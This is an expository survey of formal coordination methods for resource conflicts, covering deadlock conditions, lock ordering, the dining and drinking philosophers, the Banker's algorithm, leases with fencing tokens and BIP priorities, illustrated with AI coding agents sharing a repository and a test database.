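# Formal coordination rules for resource conflicts among autonomous AI agents

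## Resource conflicts, deadlock and learned agents

A resource conflict arises when two or more agents need a resource that they cannot freely use at once, such as a file, a database, computing capacity or a stretch of road. Programmers met the problem in the 1960s, when computers began to run several programs at the same time. The field that grew out of it, concurrent computing, has methods that rule out the worst outcomes in advance. Formal coordination rules are exact enough to prove that a certain failure cannot happen. Today the agents are often AI systems whose behaviour nobody wrote line by line, such as language models that write and test code on their own or neural networks that steer robots.

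### Two agents and two resources

Suppose two coding agents, A and B, work on the same software. Both need R, the main branch of the code repository (the official version that receives everyone's changes), and D, a test database. A is fixing a payment routine, and B is changing the layout of the database tables.

Without rules, the first danger is a race, in which the result depends on whose steps happen to come first. Dijkstra's *Hierarchical Ordering of Sequential Processes* gives an almost minimal example. Two processes, A and B, count events in a shared variable n, and each increases it in three instructions: read n, add one, write the result back. If n is 7 and both processes read it before either writes, each writes 8, and the count rises by only one after two events. A bug fix can be lost in the same way when two agents edit a source file on R.

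The remedy is mutual exclusion, the requirement that at most one agent uses a given resource at a time. It is usually enforced with a lock, a record of which agent now holds the resource; the others must wait until the holder releases it. Giving R and D a lock each removes the race. But A has to merge its repair and then test it, so it takes R and asks for D. B has to try out its new tables before it merges them, so it takes D and asks for R. Each now waits for the other, and both stop for good. This is deadlock, a state in which agents wait for each other in a circle and none can proceed. Dijkstra's *Cooperating sequential processes*, a set of lecture notes from Eindhoven, calls this the "Deadly Embrace", in which one process can go on only if somebody kills the other. Scarcity is not the cause, since either agent, working alone, could have taken both resources and finished.

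Suppose the agents give way. When A cannot get D, it releases R, pauses and starts again, and B likewise releases D when it cannot get R. If both pause for the same time, they can repeat this forever. This is called livelock, because the agents keep acting but make no progress. *Cooperating sequential processes* compares it to two people whose telephone call is cut off and who both redial and get the engaged tone. People get through after a few tries, but Dijkstra refused to rely on this for machines because the two parties might be identical. A and B may well be two copies of one language model.

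Starvation can still occur, in which one agent waits forever while others proceed. For example, agent B finishes a test, releases resource D, and takes it again each time before agent A notices that it was free, so A never gets its work done.

### The four conditions for deadlock

In 1971 Coffman, Elphick and Shoshani, in *System Deadlocks*, surveyed what designers of operating systems knew about the problem. A deadlock, they found, requires four conditions at once:

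1. **Mutual exclusion.** Tasks claim exclusive control of what they need. A and B each need R and D to themselves.
2. **Wait for.** Tasks keep what they have while they wait for more. A keeps R while it waits for D, and B keeps D while it waits for R.
3. **No preemption.** Nobody can take a resource away from its holder before the holder has finished with it. No one removes R from A or D from B.
4. **Circular wait.** Each task in a closed chain holds something that the next one is requesting. A holds R, which B needs; B holds D, which A needs.

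A designer can prevent deadlock by ruling out any one of these conditions. For example, requiring every agent to take R before D prevents a circular wait.

The fourth condition can be shown in a diagram where each resource is a point and an arrow runs from one resource to another whenever some agent holds the first and is asking for the second. If there is only one resource of each type and the first three conditions hold, there is a deadlock exactly when the arrows form a closed loop. Agent A creates the arrow from R to D, and agent B creates the arrow from D to R.

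Coffman and his co-authors also show, with a diagram they credit to Dijkstra, that deadlock becomes inevitable before any agent stops. Once A has R and B has D, they will deadlock, although both are still working and neither has asked for its second resource. Recognising the danger at that point requires knowing what each agent will ask for next, which one can look up in the code of an ordinary program.

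Deadlock does not depend on computers. In one example, there is a car at each corner of a square, and each car is waiting for the space that the next one occupies.

The textbook example of deadlock is the dining philosophers problem. According to LibreTexts' *Dining Philosopher Problem*, Dijkstra set it in 1965 as an exam exercise about computers competing for tape drives; LMU's *Dining Philosophers* credits the computer scientist Tony Hoare with the present wording. Five philosophers, who spend their lives thinking and eating, sit round a table with one fork between each pair of neighbours. Eating requires both adjacent forks, so no two neighbours can eat at the same time. The obvious rule is to pick up the left fork, then the right one, eat, and put both back. But if all five get hungry together and pick up their left forks, each waits forever for the right one. *Distributed Controller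 Synthesis for Deadlock Avoidance* (Gimbert, Mascle and colleagues, 2022) describes the same deadlock with two philosophers. Both become hungry and choose left, the first takes fork 1, the second takes fork 2, and each now needs the fork that the other holds.

### Safety and liveness

What can a program that watches A and B hope to catch? The answer turns on a distinction that Lamport's *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs* (1977) introduced. A safety property requires that something bad never happens, a liveness property that something good eventually happens. Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, made both exact. They treat a run of a system as an infinite sequence of states, and a property P as a set of such runs. Write σ for a run, σ[i] for its first i states, α for any finite beginning and β for any infinite continuation. Then:

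- P is a safety property if for every σ outside P there is an i such that σ[i] followed by β lies outside P, whatever β is.
- P is a liveness property if for every α there is some β such that α followed by β lies in P.

Mutual exclusion is a safety property. Once A and B write to R at the same time, the violation has happened and nothing later can undo it. Alpern and Schneider also class freedom from deadlock as a safety property. Deadlock is a lack of progress, but the circular wait behind it is a definite state that forms at an identifiable step. Freedom from starvation is a liveness property. If A has waited nine days for D, it may still get D on the tenth, and no finite log can establish that it never will. Freedom from livelock is also a liveness property if it means that some agent eventually gets through. Operators can avoid this difficulty by setting a deadline. "Every request for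 D succeeds within ten minutes" is a safety property, and a breach can be detected at minute ten.

Alpern and Schneider prove that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property, and a useful coordination rule needs some of each. Safety alone is easy to achieve, because a system that does nothing satisfies every safety property, as the newsletter Computer Things points out. If A and B never touched R or D, there would be no race and no deadlock, but the payment routine would stay broken.

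### Testing, checking and construction

Running A and B together many times can still miss failures, because their steps can occur in so many different orders. If A and B take ten steps each, their steps can interleave in 184,756 ways, and a third agent with ten steps brings the number above five trillion. Dijkstra's lecture notes go through a series of plausible programs for mutual exclusion between two processes. One lets both into the critical section at once, the next can block both forever, and the one after that can livelock, each only under an unlucky timing that a test might never hit. People who had played with the problem began to doubt that it had a solution, until the mathematician Th. J. Dekker found one.

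*System Design in the Era of IoT* (Sifakis, 2018) describes verification as a search for conclusive evidence that a system has a given property. Unlike testing, verification aims to be exhaustive. One builds a model of the finished system, states the property formally and checks all of the model's behaviours. The explosion of possible orders is a problem here too. Complexity grows exponentially with the number of components, and for that reason Inria's *Rigorous System Design* describes complete checking after the fact as practically infeasible.

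The alternative is to make the system correct by construction, so that the property follows from the design rules and needs no testing afterwards. Dijkstra's semaphore is the classic example. A semaphore is a shared counter that can never fall below zero. An operation called P lowers it by one, or puts the caller to sleep if it is already zero. An operation called V raises it by one and so lets a sleeper continue. The counter starts at 1, and every agent must perform P before using R and V afterwards. The counter plus the number of agents using R is then always 1, because P lowers the counter by one and raises the number of users by one, and V does the reverse. Since the counter cannot be negative, at most one agent can use R at a time. This holds for any number of agents, at any speed, whatever they do with R while they have it.

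Dijkstra treated the dining philosophers the same way. He began with the restriction that no two neighbours may eat at once, and worked out that a philosopher can become able to start eating only when he becomes hungry or a neighbour leaves the table. The program tests for this only when one of those events occurs. It cannot deadlock, but Dijkstra notes that two neighbours can starve the philosopher between them, because the program does nothing to prevent it.

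Such guarantees also don't always hold in combination. *Robust Software Development for University-Built Satellites* (2020) describes design patterns, which it calls architectures, that each enforce a property on the components inside them. Combining two architectures preserves both safety properties but may introduce deadlock, because each one restricts the moves available to the components. Designers therefore have to check for deadlock afterwards with a separate tool. The locks on R and D were each correct, but together they caused the deadlock between A and B.

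### Social laws

AI researchers use the term "social laws" for restrictions on agents' behavior that are fixed in advance. Shoham and Tennenholtz (1995), in *On social laws for artificial agent societies*, mention a project to fill a building at Stanford with about a hundred mobile robots, each programmed by a different member of the department. No single person could program them all, and if the robots relied entirely on negotiation, they might have to bargain at every step. Shoham and Tennenholtz proposed a middle course, a few conventions that every programmer follows and can assume the others follow. For example, if every robot keeps to the right of the path, they avoid head-on collisions without exchanging messages.

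A law can be too strict. A ban on all movement, for example, prevents every collision but also all progress. They therefore take the set of states that agents may want to reach, and call a law *useful* if an agent in any of these states has a lawful plan for reaching any other that is certain to work whatever the other agents do within the law.

Their two traffic laws for robots on an n by n grid differ greatly in efficiency. The first sends every robot along the same winding route through all the squares. All robots arrive without colliding, but one may need on the order of n² steps to reach a nearby square. The second uses one-way lanes on a coarser grid, lets robots through junctions in order of arrival, and has elaborate rules for the areas in between. If there are few robots for the size of the grid and they can perceive their immediate neighbours, a journey that would take t steps on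 an empty grid can be completed in about t + 2n. A journey of n squares then takes about three times as long as it would alone. The general problem of finding a useful law automatically is NP-complete, so no polynomial-time method for it is known.

"Take R before D" would be a social law for A and B. It forbids B's original plan and leaves both agents able to finish. But social laws depend on agents obeying them. Near the end of their paper, Shoham and Tennenholtz ask, "How vulnerable is the society to rogue agents?" and leave the question to later work.

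### Agents that learn

In 1995, a programmer made an agent obey the law by writing a program that kept it, and a colleague could check that program. A learned agent's behaviour comes from training rather than from a program that a person wrote and can check line by line. The agent acts on a policy, a rule for choosing its next action from what it has observed. The policy is usually a neural network. The network's owner can print every number in it, but the billions of numbers in a large language model include no line that reads "release D when the tests have finished".

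Nobody can currently verify a learned policy in general, even though the network is an exact description of itself. The policy's inputs are whatever text, code or camera images the agent may come across, and no one can check them all. A requirement such as "asks for D only when it needs D" also has no agreed formal statement over those inputs. Researchers can prove narrow properties of small networks, but they are far from proving how a language model will behave in a repository.

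The policy may also change. Sifakis explains that standards for critical systems require designers to fully establish trustworthiness at design time and forbid later modification; aircraft makers even stockpile enough microprocessors for an estimated fifty years of production. Developers of language models replace their models far more often. *Asimovian Adaptive Agents* (2011) observes that earlier work on verifying coordinated agents had not addressed how to re-verify learning agents efficiently. It also doubts that a designer can foresee every social law that adapting agents will need.

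One can still tell A and B to take R before D. For a learned agent, that instruction is another input that influences what the policy does next, and experiments are needed to measure how reliably it does so.

Coffman and his co-authors distinguished two ways to constrain requests for resources. Designers can build the constraint into the system, so that no task can violate it, or require all programs to follow a convention. IBM's OS/360 operating system used both. It acquired storage, devices and data sets for each step of a job in a fixed order, which prevented certain deadlocks, but programs could still create a circular wait by using or misusing its locking commands. Dijkstra's semaphore also depends on how programs behave. The proof assumes that every agent performs P before it touches R, and an agent that stops while holding R blocks every other agent that needs R. Someone who can read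 the programs can check beforehand that agents will perform P and won't stop while holding R. Nobody can check this for an agent whose program is unreadable, which raises the question of which methods would still bind it.

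## Mutual exclusion and deadlock prevention

Coffman and colleagues divided the remedies for deadlock into prevention, avoidance and detection. Prevention permanently rules out one of the four conditions required for deadlock, avoidance examines each request before granting it, and detection lets deadlocks happen and then breaks them. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Deadlock Handling among Autonomous Mobile Robots* (Müller, 2025) still uses this division for warehouse robots. Two agents can safely share a file only while neither is editing it, so mutual exclusion is necessary wherever agents modify a shared resource, and the methods work on the other three conditions.

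### A fixed order for requests

Havender's *Avoiding deadlock in multitasking systems* (1968) set out rules that came from the design of IBM's OS/360. The first is that all tasks should request resources in the same order. In the exact form given in Temple University's *CIS 307* lecture notes, resources are numbered from 1 to r, and no process may request a resource while it holds one with a higher number.

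The rule removes the fourth condition, circular wait, and the proof takes a few lines. Suppose that n agents wait in a circle: agent 1 waits for something that agent 2 holds, agent 2 for something that agent 3 holds, and so on, until agent n waits for something that agent 1 holds. Write w₁ for the number of the resource that agent 1 is waiting for, w₂ for agent 2's, and so on. Agent 2 holds resource w₁ and has asked for w₂, so the rule gives w₁ < w₂. The same step applies to every agent in turn, and going once round the circle gives

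w₁ < w₂ < … < wₙ < w₁.

No number is smaller than itself, so the circle cannot exist. Timing plays no part in the argument, nor does the number of agents.

Let R, the main branch, be number 1 and D, the test database, number 2. Agent A's plan already obeys the rule, but B's breaks it, so B must now take R first. If A already has R, B waits without holding anything, so A can take D, finish and release both. This order delays everyone else who wants to merge, because B has to hold R throughout its trial but needs it only at the end. Reversing the numbers would suit B but make A take D before it needs it.

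In the dining philosophers problem, the rule "left fork before right" can deadlock because it is not a global order on the forks, though it can easily look like one. If the forks are numbered 1 to 5 round the table, four philosophers have the lower number on their left, but the fifth has fork 5 on the left and fork 1 on the right. Under a global order, every philosopher takes the lower-numbered fork first, so the fifth must start with the right. Gimbert and colleagues give algorithms that check whether such a rule can deadlock, provided that agents use locks in restricted ways.

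IBM's OS/360 designers initially got the order of resource acquisition wrong, even though they could read every line of their program. Each step of a job needed a region of main memory and devices such as tape drives. The designers first meant the program to always acquire devices before a region. But when one step ended, the routine that fetched devices for the next step ran inside the previous step's region. From the second step on, the program held a region while requesting devices, which reversed the order and made deadlock possible. In the final design, the program acquires data sets first, then the region, then the devices. A coding agent also occupies things it may not count as resources, such as the virtual machine it runs on.

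Under resource ordering, B must know when it takes D whether it will need R later. If it finds out halfway through, it has to release D and start again in the right order.

Havender offers alternatives for cases where a common order is impractical. An agent can request all its resources at once and start only when it has them, which removes the second condition, holding resources while waiting for others. OS/360 did this for data sets, using a list it compiled as it read in each job. Resources then sit idle until the task needs them, and the list has to be complete. *CoAgent* (2026), a study of concurrency control for language-model agents, observes that such agents search entire repositories and fetch surrounding context as they work, so a complete list might cover most of the project.

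An agent can also release everything it holds whenever a further request fails, then request all the resources it needs together. This removes the third condition, no preemption, but Coffman and colleagues consider it convenient only for resources whose state is easy to save and restore, such as a processor. B would have to undo its partial changes to the tables each time a request failed.

Havender's last suggestion is that the agent do something else instead of waiting. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini used this approach with 16 copies of Anthropic's language model. Each agent claimed a task by adding a text file to a shared folder. If two agents claimed the same task, the version-control program git forced the second to pick another, so the rule did not depend on the agents' willingness to cooperate. But the claims covered tasks, not code. When the agents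 moved on to compiling the Linux kernel, which is one giant task, they all hit the same bug, fixed it separately and overwrote each other's changes.

### Precedence that passes between neighbours

A global numbering works only if someone issues it and every agent knows it. *The Drinking Philosophers Problem* (Chandy and Misra, 1984) shows how to resolve resource conflicts among agents that know only their neighbours and communicate by messages.

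Chandy and Misra explain why some asymmetry is unavoidable. A deterministic rule has no basis for favouring either of two identical agents in identical situations, so they need a distinguishing mark or a random choice. Chandy and Misra credit Daniel Lehmann and Michael Rabin with showing that no perfectly symmetric solution to the dining philosophers problem works without randomness. An identity number can settle a conflict, but if the lowest number always wins, the agent with the highest may starve, so the advantage has to pass between agents.

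Dijkstra's *Two starvation-free solutions of a general exclusion problem* generalises the round table of the dining philosophers problem to a graph in which each point is an agent and a line joins any two that might compete. Chandy and Misra use such a graph and turn each line into an arrow from the agent with precedence to the one that must give way. Suppose p has precedence over q and r, and q over r. After its turn, p yields to both neighbours at once, and the ranking becomes q, r, p. After q's turn, it becomes r, p, q.

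No central program keeps these arrows. The agents read them off the forks, which can be clean or dirty:

- A fork becomes dirty when its holder eats with it.
- A philosopher who is not eating must hand over a dirty fork on request, and cleans it before sending it.
- A philosopher may keep a clean fork until he has eaten with it.

An agent holding a fork has precedence over the neighbour who shares it only while the fork is clean. When B asks for fork D, which A holds dirty and is not using, A cleans it and sends it over. If A then asks for it back, B may refuse until it has run its test. The test leaves D dirty, so B must then give it up. This prevents B from taking D repeatedly while A waits, which is how A starved in the earlier example.

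The proof that agents cannot deadlock shows that the arrows never form a cycle if the forks start in an arrangement without one. Sending a fork changes both its holder and its state, which leaves the arrow unchanged. Arrows turn only when an agent eats, and eating leaves all of that agent's arrows pointing towards it. A cycle through the agent would need an arrow leading out of it, so eating cannot create one.

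No philosopher starves, either. A hungry philosopher with no one above him gets every fork he lacks, because his neighbours hold only dirty forks. A philosopher one level down waits only for those above him, who will eat and then have to give way, and the same reasoning applies at every lower level. A philosopher with d neighbours needs at most 2d messages before a meal.

Dining philosophers need all of their forks every time, but an agent may need one file today and three others tomorrow. Chandy and Misra therefore introduced the drinking philosophers problem, in which each pair of neighbours shares a bottle and a thirsty philosopher needs only some of their bottles, a different set each time. Neighbours can drink at the same time if they use different bottles. However, this can make the philosophers symmetric again, because everyone in a ring may be drinking from their left bottle and then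 want both, so that nothing distinguishes one philosopher from another.

Their solution keeps the forks only to break ties. A thirsty philosopher also becomes hungry and starts to collect forks. He gives up a bottle when a neighbour asks for it, unless he needs it and is either drinking or holding the fork they share. The forks circulate fairly, so everyone who stays thirsty eventually holds all his forks and can then collect every bottle he needs. Each drinking session takes at most four messages per neighbour. Distributed Algorithms' *Resource Management*, a teaching page on the same problem, ranks the agents by their clock readings instead.

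The method removes circular wait without a global numbering, but it requires more of each agent than ordering does. An agent must answer its neighbours' requests even when it needs no resources itself, and must keep an honest record of which forks are dirty. The proofs also assume that every meal ends. An agent that keeps a dirty fork starves its neighbour, which may be holding clean forks that others need.

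### The Banker's algorithm

Avoidance leaves all four conditions possible but keeps the agents out of states where a deadlock could become unavoidable. The best-known method is Dijkstra's Banker's algorithm, which allocates interchangeable units such as pages of memory or GPUs (the processors on which most AI models run). In *The mathematics behind the Banker's Algorithm* (Dijkstra, 1982), every agent states in advance the most units it may need at once. Its *loan* is the number of units it now holds, and its *claim* is its stated need minus its loan. A state is *safe* if the banker, which allocates the units, has a strategy certain to satisfy every present and future request in finite time. The banker grants a request only if the resulting state is safe.

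For example, three agents might share 10 GPUs. They need at most 7, 5 and 4 GPUs respectively and currently hold 4, 2 and 2, so two are free.

| Agent | Maximum need | Holds now | Claim now | Holds after one more for the first agent | Claim after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 7 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 2 |
| Second | 5 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Third | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Free | | 2 | | 1 | |

To check whether the current state is safe, the banker looks for an agent whose claim the free units can cover. The third agent qualifies, since it can ask for at most 2 more. Once it finishes and returns everything, 4 GPUs are free. That covers the first agent's claim of 3, and once the first agent finishes, 8 are free, which is enough for the second agent to finish too. All three can complete their work even if each asks for its maximum, so the state is safe.

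Now the first agent asks for one more GPU. Granting the request would leave one GPU free and the three agents with remaining claims of 2, 3 and 2. If every agent then asked for its full claim before returning anything, none could finish, so the banker must refuse even though two GPUs are free. It could lend one of them to the third agent, which would then need only the other to finish. The first agent gets its GPU once the third has finished.

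The banker's algorithm can quickly search for an order in which every agent can finish because it never has to backtrack. Each agent that finishes returns the resources it borrowed, so choosing one candidate before another cannot prevent a later agent from finishing. Dijkstra proves that if one attempt to find such an order fails, none exists.

By the same reasoning, when A holds R and may still need D, the banker's algorithm refuses B's request for D, even though D is free. Granting it would make deadlock inevitable while both agents were still working.

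NYU's lecture notes *Operating Systems* (2008) point out that an unsafe state need not end in deadlock. The first agent might have finished with 5 GPUs and never asked for the other 2. Because the banker's algorithm assumes the worst case, some of its refusals turn out to be unnecessary. Inflated estimates lead to more of these refusals. If all three agents cautiously declared a need of 10 GPUs, the algorithm could allocate GPUs to only one of them at a time. Dijkstra wrote that his note was no sign of renewed interest in the algorithm as a scheduling method.

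The banker's algorithm can enforce an agent's stated maximum by refusing any request that would exceed it. It cannot make an agent finish and release its resources, although its proof assumes that every agent does. A learned agent may also have no good way to state its maximum in advance, because the amount of computing a task needs often becomes clear only while the agent is working on it.

### Detecting a deadlock and choosing a victim

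A system can detect deadlock without forecasts by keeping a wait-for graph. Each node is an agent, and an arrow runs from one agent to another when the first is waiting for a resource that the second holds. If there is only one unit of each resource, a closed loop means deadlock, as in the earlier resource diagram.

With several units of each type, a loop may be harmless, because an agent outside it may return a unit. For this case, Coffman and colleagues describe a test that resembles the banker's algorithm but uses agents' current requests rather than the requests they might make. The test finds an agent whose request can be met from the free units, adds that agent's holdings to the pool, and repeats until no such agent is left. Any remaining agents are deadlocked. If the banker's algorithm had wrongly granted the fifth GPU, requests of 2, 3 and 2 would leave all three agents stuck. If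 the second agent requested only 1, it could finish, and then so could the others.

The graph includes only the waits that the system can detect. Havender gives the example of a task waiting for an event when the control program cannot determine which other task is supposed to announce it. The same problem arises whenever language-model agents wait for each other's replies. If agent A holds resource R and waits for a message from agent B, while B waits for R, no lock table contains the whole cycle.

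Breaking a deadlock requires taking resources away from at least one of the tasks involved. The crudest method is to abort every deadlocked task. Coffman and colleagues describe a gentler method that assigns a penalty to removing each type of resource, then searches for the set of removals with the lowest total penalty that lets the remaining tasks proceed. They add that the penalty should also depend on how long a task has been running and perhaps on its priority.

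Occasional losses were acceptable in most systems of 1971 because deadlock was rare. *CoAgent* reports that databases hold locks for milliseconds, while language-model agents that stop to think between reading and writing hold them for minutes. In its benchmarks with heavy competition, agents under two-phase locking (a standard database rule for taking and releasing locks) deadlocked 0.81 times per trial and finished, on average, only 1.04 times as fast as agents working one after another. At that rate, agents are routinely aborted to break deadlocks, and each loses minutes of paid model time.

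Lost model time can be bought again, but some losses are permanent. If the system picks B as its victim, a database that logs its changes can restore D's old tables. The log cannot undo an email B has already sent to customers or an order it has placed for a part, and another agent may have acted on what B wrote. Coffman and colleagues observed that the cost of preemption may be "effectively infinite" where it destroys a task's progress, and effects outside the computer come closest to that. It would therefore be sensible to prefer a victim that has only read or drafted so far, which requires a record of what each agent has done.

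### Leases and numbered tokens

All of these methods assume that an agent will eventually release the resources it acquires. *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, Lin's account of experiments at the software company Cursor, reports that coding agents held locks too long or forgot to release them, and that some failed while holding one. Even when the locks worked, twenty agents slowed to the throughput of two or three.

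The usual solution is a lease, a lock that expires unless its holder renews it. A lease removes the third condition because the system can take the resource back. *LAP* (2026), a protocol through which AI agents operate laboratory instruments, grants exclusive leases so that a crashed agent cannot block an instrument indefinitely. An emergency stop bypasses the lease.

Expiry creates a new danger, because the old holder may still be alive. Kleppmann (2016), in *How to do distributed locking*, describes how this corrupts data. In the following version, agents A and B both need to change a list of test accounts in D:

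| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:00:00 | The lock service grants A a 60-second lease on D. A reads the list. |
| 12:00:10 | A's process stalls. |
| 12:01:00 | A's lease expires. A does not notice. |
| 12:01:05 | The lock service grants B a 60-second lease on D. B reads the same list. |
| 12:01:20 | B adds an account and writes the list back. |
| 12:01:30 | A resumes and writes its own version, which it made from the old list. |

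D accepts A's write, which erases B's account. B's lease still has 35 seconds left, so both agents have used D when only B was entitled to, even though the lock service worked correctly.

Checking the clock just before writing does not help, because A can stall between the check and the write. The message can also arrive late. Kleppmann cites an incident at GitHub in which the network delayed packets by about 90 seconds, and says the database HBase once had this bug.

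The solution is a fencing token, a number that the lock service increases with every lease it grants. Suppose A gets 33 and B gets 34. Each agent sends its token with its requests, and D records the highest one it has received. When A's write arrives at 12:01:30 with token 33, D rejects it because it has already received 34.

Using tokens only on writes can still lose an update. If A's write had arrived at 12:01:10, after B had read the list but before B wrote, D would not yet have received token 34. D would have accepted A's version, and B would then have overwritten it. Kleppmann recommends sending a token with every access under the lock, including reads. D would then have received 34 with B's read and rejected A's write.

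Fencing suits learned agents because it requires little of them. In *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, Jarmak (2026) describes a stale worker that acts correctly on the information it has but has not been told that it lost its authority. Only the check at the protected resource stops it. Jarmak adds that a current token entitles an agent's change to normal validation but does not imply that the change is correct.

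Fencing tokens work only if the resource checks them. *SuperLocalMemory 4.0* (2026), a memory system for AI agents, issues fencing tokens with its locks but does not check them on ordinary storage writes, so the locks are only advisory. *LeaseGuard* (2026), which controls what privileged language-model agents may do, likewise protects a lease only if every access goes through it.

Kleppmann separates locks that prevent duplicated effort from locks that protect correctness, and the first kind needs less care. If two agents claim the same bug by mistake, they duplicate work, so a simple lease is good enough. He criticized Redlock, an algorithm that grants a lease when a majority of independent servers agree, because its safety depends on timing. Salvatore Sanfilippo, who created the Redis database, defended it as safe in practice. According to the explainer *The Redlock Algorithm*, both agree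 that fencing tokens give stronger guarantees where the resource supports them.

The system's designer also has to choose how long a lease lasts. A long lease keeps other agents waiting after its holder crashes, while a short one cuts off healthy agents. If a language model needs a minute to write out its change, a 30-second lease expires before the change is ready. Renewal helps, but Carlini found that Claude cannot tell the time and will spend hours running tests, so an agent may not renew its lease on time. The program around the model can renew it instead, but if it does so for as long as the process is running, an agent stuck in a loop keeps its resource forever. *LeaseGuard* lists reliable renewal, or an expiry that takes account of the holder's health, as a further requirement.

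Expiry also does not undo actions the holder has already taken. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (2026) uses its token numbers to reject late holders, but never as evidence that an earlier action did not happen. If A sent a payment order before it stalled, B must not conclude from its own newer token that the payment still has to be made. Jarmak recommends that a worker record its intention and an identifying number before it acts on the outside world. A replacement can then repeat the request under the same number, and the bank can recognise the duplicate if it keeps such numbers.

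The methods differ in what they need to know beforehand and in how an agent could defeat them:

| Method | Information needed in advance | Can an agent break the rule if nothing enforces it? |
|---|---|---|
| Global ordering | A numbering of all resources; whether the agent will later need a lower number | Yes, by asking for a lower number while holding a higher one |
| Requesting everything at once | The complete list of resources for the task | Yes, by asking for more later |
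| Releasing after a refusal | None, but the agent must be able to save and restore its work | Yes, by keeping what it holds |
| Dining and drinking philosophers | Each agent's neighbours; a starting arrangement without a circle | Yes, by keeping a dirty fork or never finishing |
| Banker's algorithm | Each agent's maximum need | Yes, by using units without asking or never returning them |
| Detection and a victim | None; a record of current waits and of the cost of each removal | Yes, by continuing to use the resource after losing it |
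| Lease without tokens | A reasonable duration | Yes, by writing after expiry, even unknowingly |
| Lease with fencing tokens | A reasonable duration; a resource that can compare tokens | Yes, if the resource skips the check; otherwise it rejects an old token once it has seen a newer one |

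## Priorities between agents

A priority is a rule that determines which of several possible actions or agents goes first. It can settle which of several waiting agents goes next, and whether an agent should leave a free resource alone because taking it would lead to deadlock. A lock only keeps other agents out while its holder works, so it settles neither question.

### The BIP framework

Sifakis and colleagues made priority one of the three layers of BIP (behaviour, interaction, priority), a framework for designing systems that are correct by construction. *A Note on the Expressiveness of BIP* (Baranov and Bliudze, 2016) gives the formal definitions. Each component is a set of states with transitions between them, and each transition is labelled with one or more ports, through which the component can synchronise with others. An interaction is a set of ports that fire together. The designer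 lists the permitted interactions, and each is possible only when every participating component is ready for it.

The priority layer is a strict partial order on these interactions, written a ≺ b when b ranks above a. No interaction ranks above itself, and if a ≺ b and b ≺ c, then a ≺ c. Many pairs may have no ranking at all. The rule is:

*a* may fire in a state if *a* is possible there and no *b* with *a* ≺ *b* is possible there.

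Take the coding agents A and B again, with the main branch R and the test database D. The two agents and the two locks are four components. "A takes R" is an interaction between A and the lock on R, possible only when A has reached that point in its work and the lock is free. Two priorities prevent the deadlock:

- B takes D ≺ A takes D
- A takes R ≺ B takes R

If agent A takes resource R first, "A takes D" becomes possible, so agent B may not take resource D. A then takes D, finishes and releases both resources. If B takes D first, "B takes R" becomes possible, so A may not take R. With priorities, each agent can keep the order that suits it, whereas a global order for requests forced B to change its plan.

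Priorities only remove options, but they never create a deadlock. Baranov and Bliudze restate an earlier result that a state is a deadlock with priorities exactly when it is one without them. Suppose some interaction is possible in a state. It may fire unless a higher-ranked interaction is also possible, in which case the same reasoning applies to that one. Because there are finitely many interactions and the ranking has no cycles, repeating this step eventually reaches an interaction that may fire.

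The proof works for any acyclic ranking, but a circular ranking can create a deadlock. Baranov and Bliudze give the example of a component where p may fire only if r is impossible, and r only if p is impossible. In a state where both are possible, neither can fire. The system must also permit the higher-ranked interaction, because otherwise that interaction could block lower-ranked ones without ever firing.

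The two priorities help only by making the state in which A holds R and B holds D unreachable. That state is still a deadlock, and the result does not cover removing deadlocks. The priorities also depend on an accurate model. If A spends ten minutes merging before it is ready for D, "A takes D" is not possible during that time, and B may take D. The designer would have to include the merge in the model and rank "B takes D" below it too. For a learned agent, nobody can identify such steps in advance.

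### Computing the priorities

Cheng, Bensalem and colleagues (2011), in *Algorithms for Synthesizing Priorities in Component-based Systems*, describe how a program can find suitable priorities by itself, which they call priority synthesis. It works backwards from failure:

1. Mark every deadlock and every other state that the designer has declared dangerous. Then keep adding states from which all actions lead to marked ones.
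2. Look for reachable, unmarked states that offer both an action leading into the marked set and an action that avoids it. These are the last points at which the system can still escape.
3. At each such point, propose to rank the dangerous action below a safe one.
4. Choose a set of proposals that fit together without a circle. A SAT solver, a program that searches for a way to satisfy many yes-or-no conditions at once, does this.

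For A and B, step 1 marks only the state in which A holds R and B holds D. Step 2 finds two points of escape, one where A holds R and B holds nothing, and one where B holds D and A holds nothing. Step 3 gives exactly the two priorities above.

The solver is necessary because priorities are stateless, meaning that a ranking applies in every state, even if the danger that prompted it exists in only one. If one state requires a ≺ b and another requires b ≺ a, the solver has to find a different safe action for one of those states. If none exists, no set of priorities works, though a rule that takes the current state into account might.

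Intervening late also leaves the agents more freedom. Cheng and colleagues give an example of a system that a designer could make safe by restricting its first step, but this would remove most of its behaviour. Ranking actions only at the points of escape preserves far more of it.

Priority synthesis is NP-complete in the number of states of the whole system, and that number grows exponentially with the number of components. Cheng and colleagues therefore use an incomplete search, which can miss a solution that exists. In one of their examples, a model of distributed communication, every priority the program found compared two actions of the same component, so each component could apply its own priorities without a central coordinator.

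### Starvation and priority inversion

A fixed ranking, like fixed identity numbers, can starve the lowest-ranked agent of resources. A common remedy is to raise an agent's priority while it waits, so that it eventually outranks all the others.

Priority inversion is harder to spot because it arises from a ranking and a lock that are each sensible on their own. Suppose three agents, High, Middle and Low, share one GPU. The scheduler always runs the highest-ranked agent that is ready, interrupting a lower-ranked one if necessary. High and Low also need the lock on D, which nobody can take from its holder. Low's job takes four minutes, High's takes two minutes, and Middle's takes an hour and does not involve D.

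| Minute | Ranking alone | With priority inheritance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Low takes D and starts | Low takes D and starts |
| 1 | High asks for D and waits; Low continues | High asks for D and waits; Low inherits High's rank |
| 2 | Middle arrives and takes the GPU from Low | Middle arrives and waits |
| 4 | Middle is running | Low finishes, releases D and returns to its old rank; High starts |
| 6 | Middle is running | High finishes; Middle starts |
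| 62 | Middle finishes; Low resumes | Middle is running |
| 64 | Low releases D; High starts | Middle is running |
| 66 | High finishes | Middle finishes |

Under the ranking alone, High finishes an hour late because of a lower-ranked agent that does not compete with it for D. Priority inheritance prevents this by giving any agent that holds up a higher-ranked one the higher rank until it is out of the way. If Low were waiting for a fourth agent, that agent would inherit the rank too. *Time-Independent Planning for Multiple Moving Agents* (2020) traces the idea to work on resource scheduling by Sha, Rajkumar and Lehoczky in 1990.

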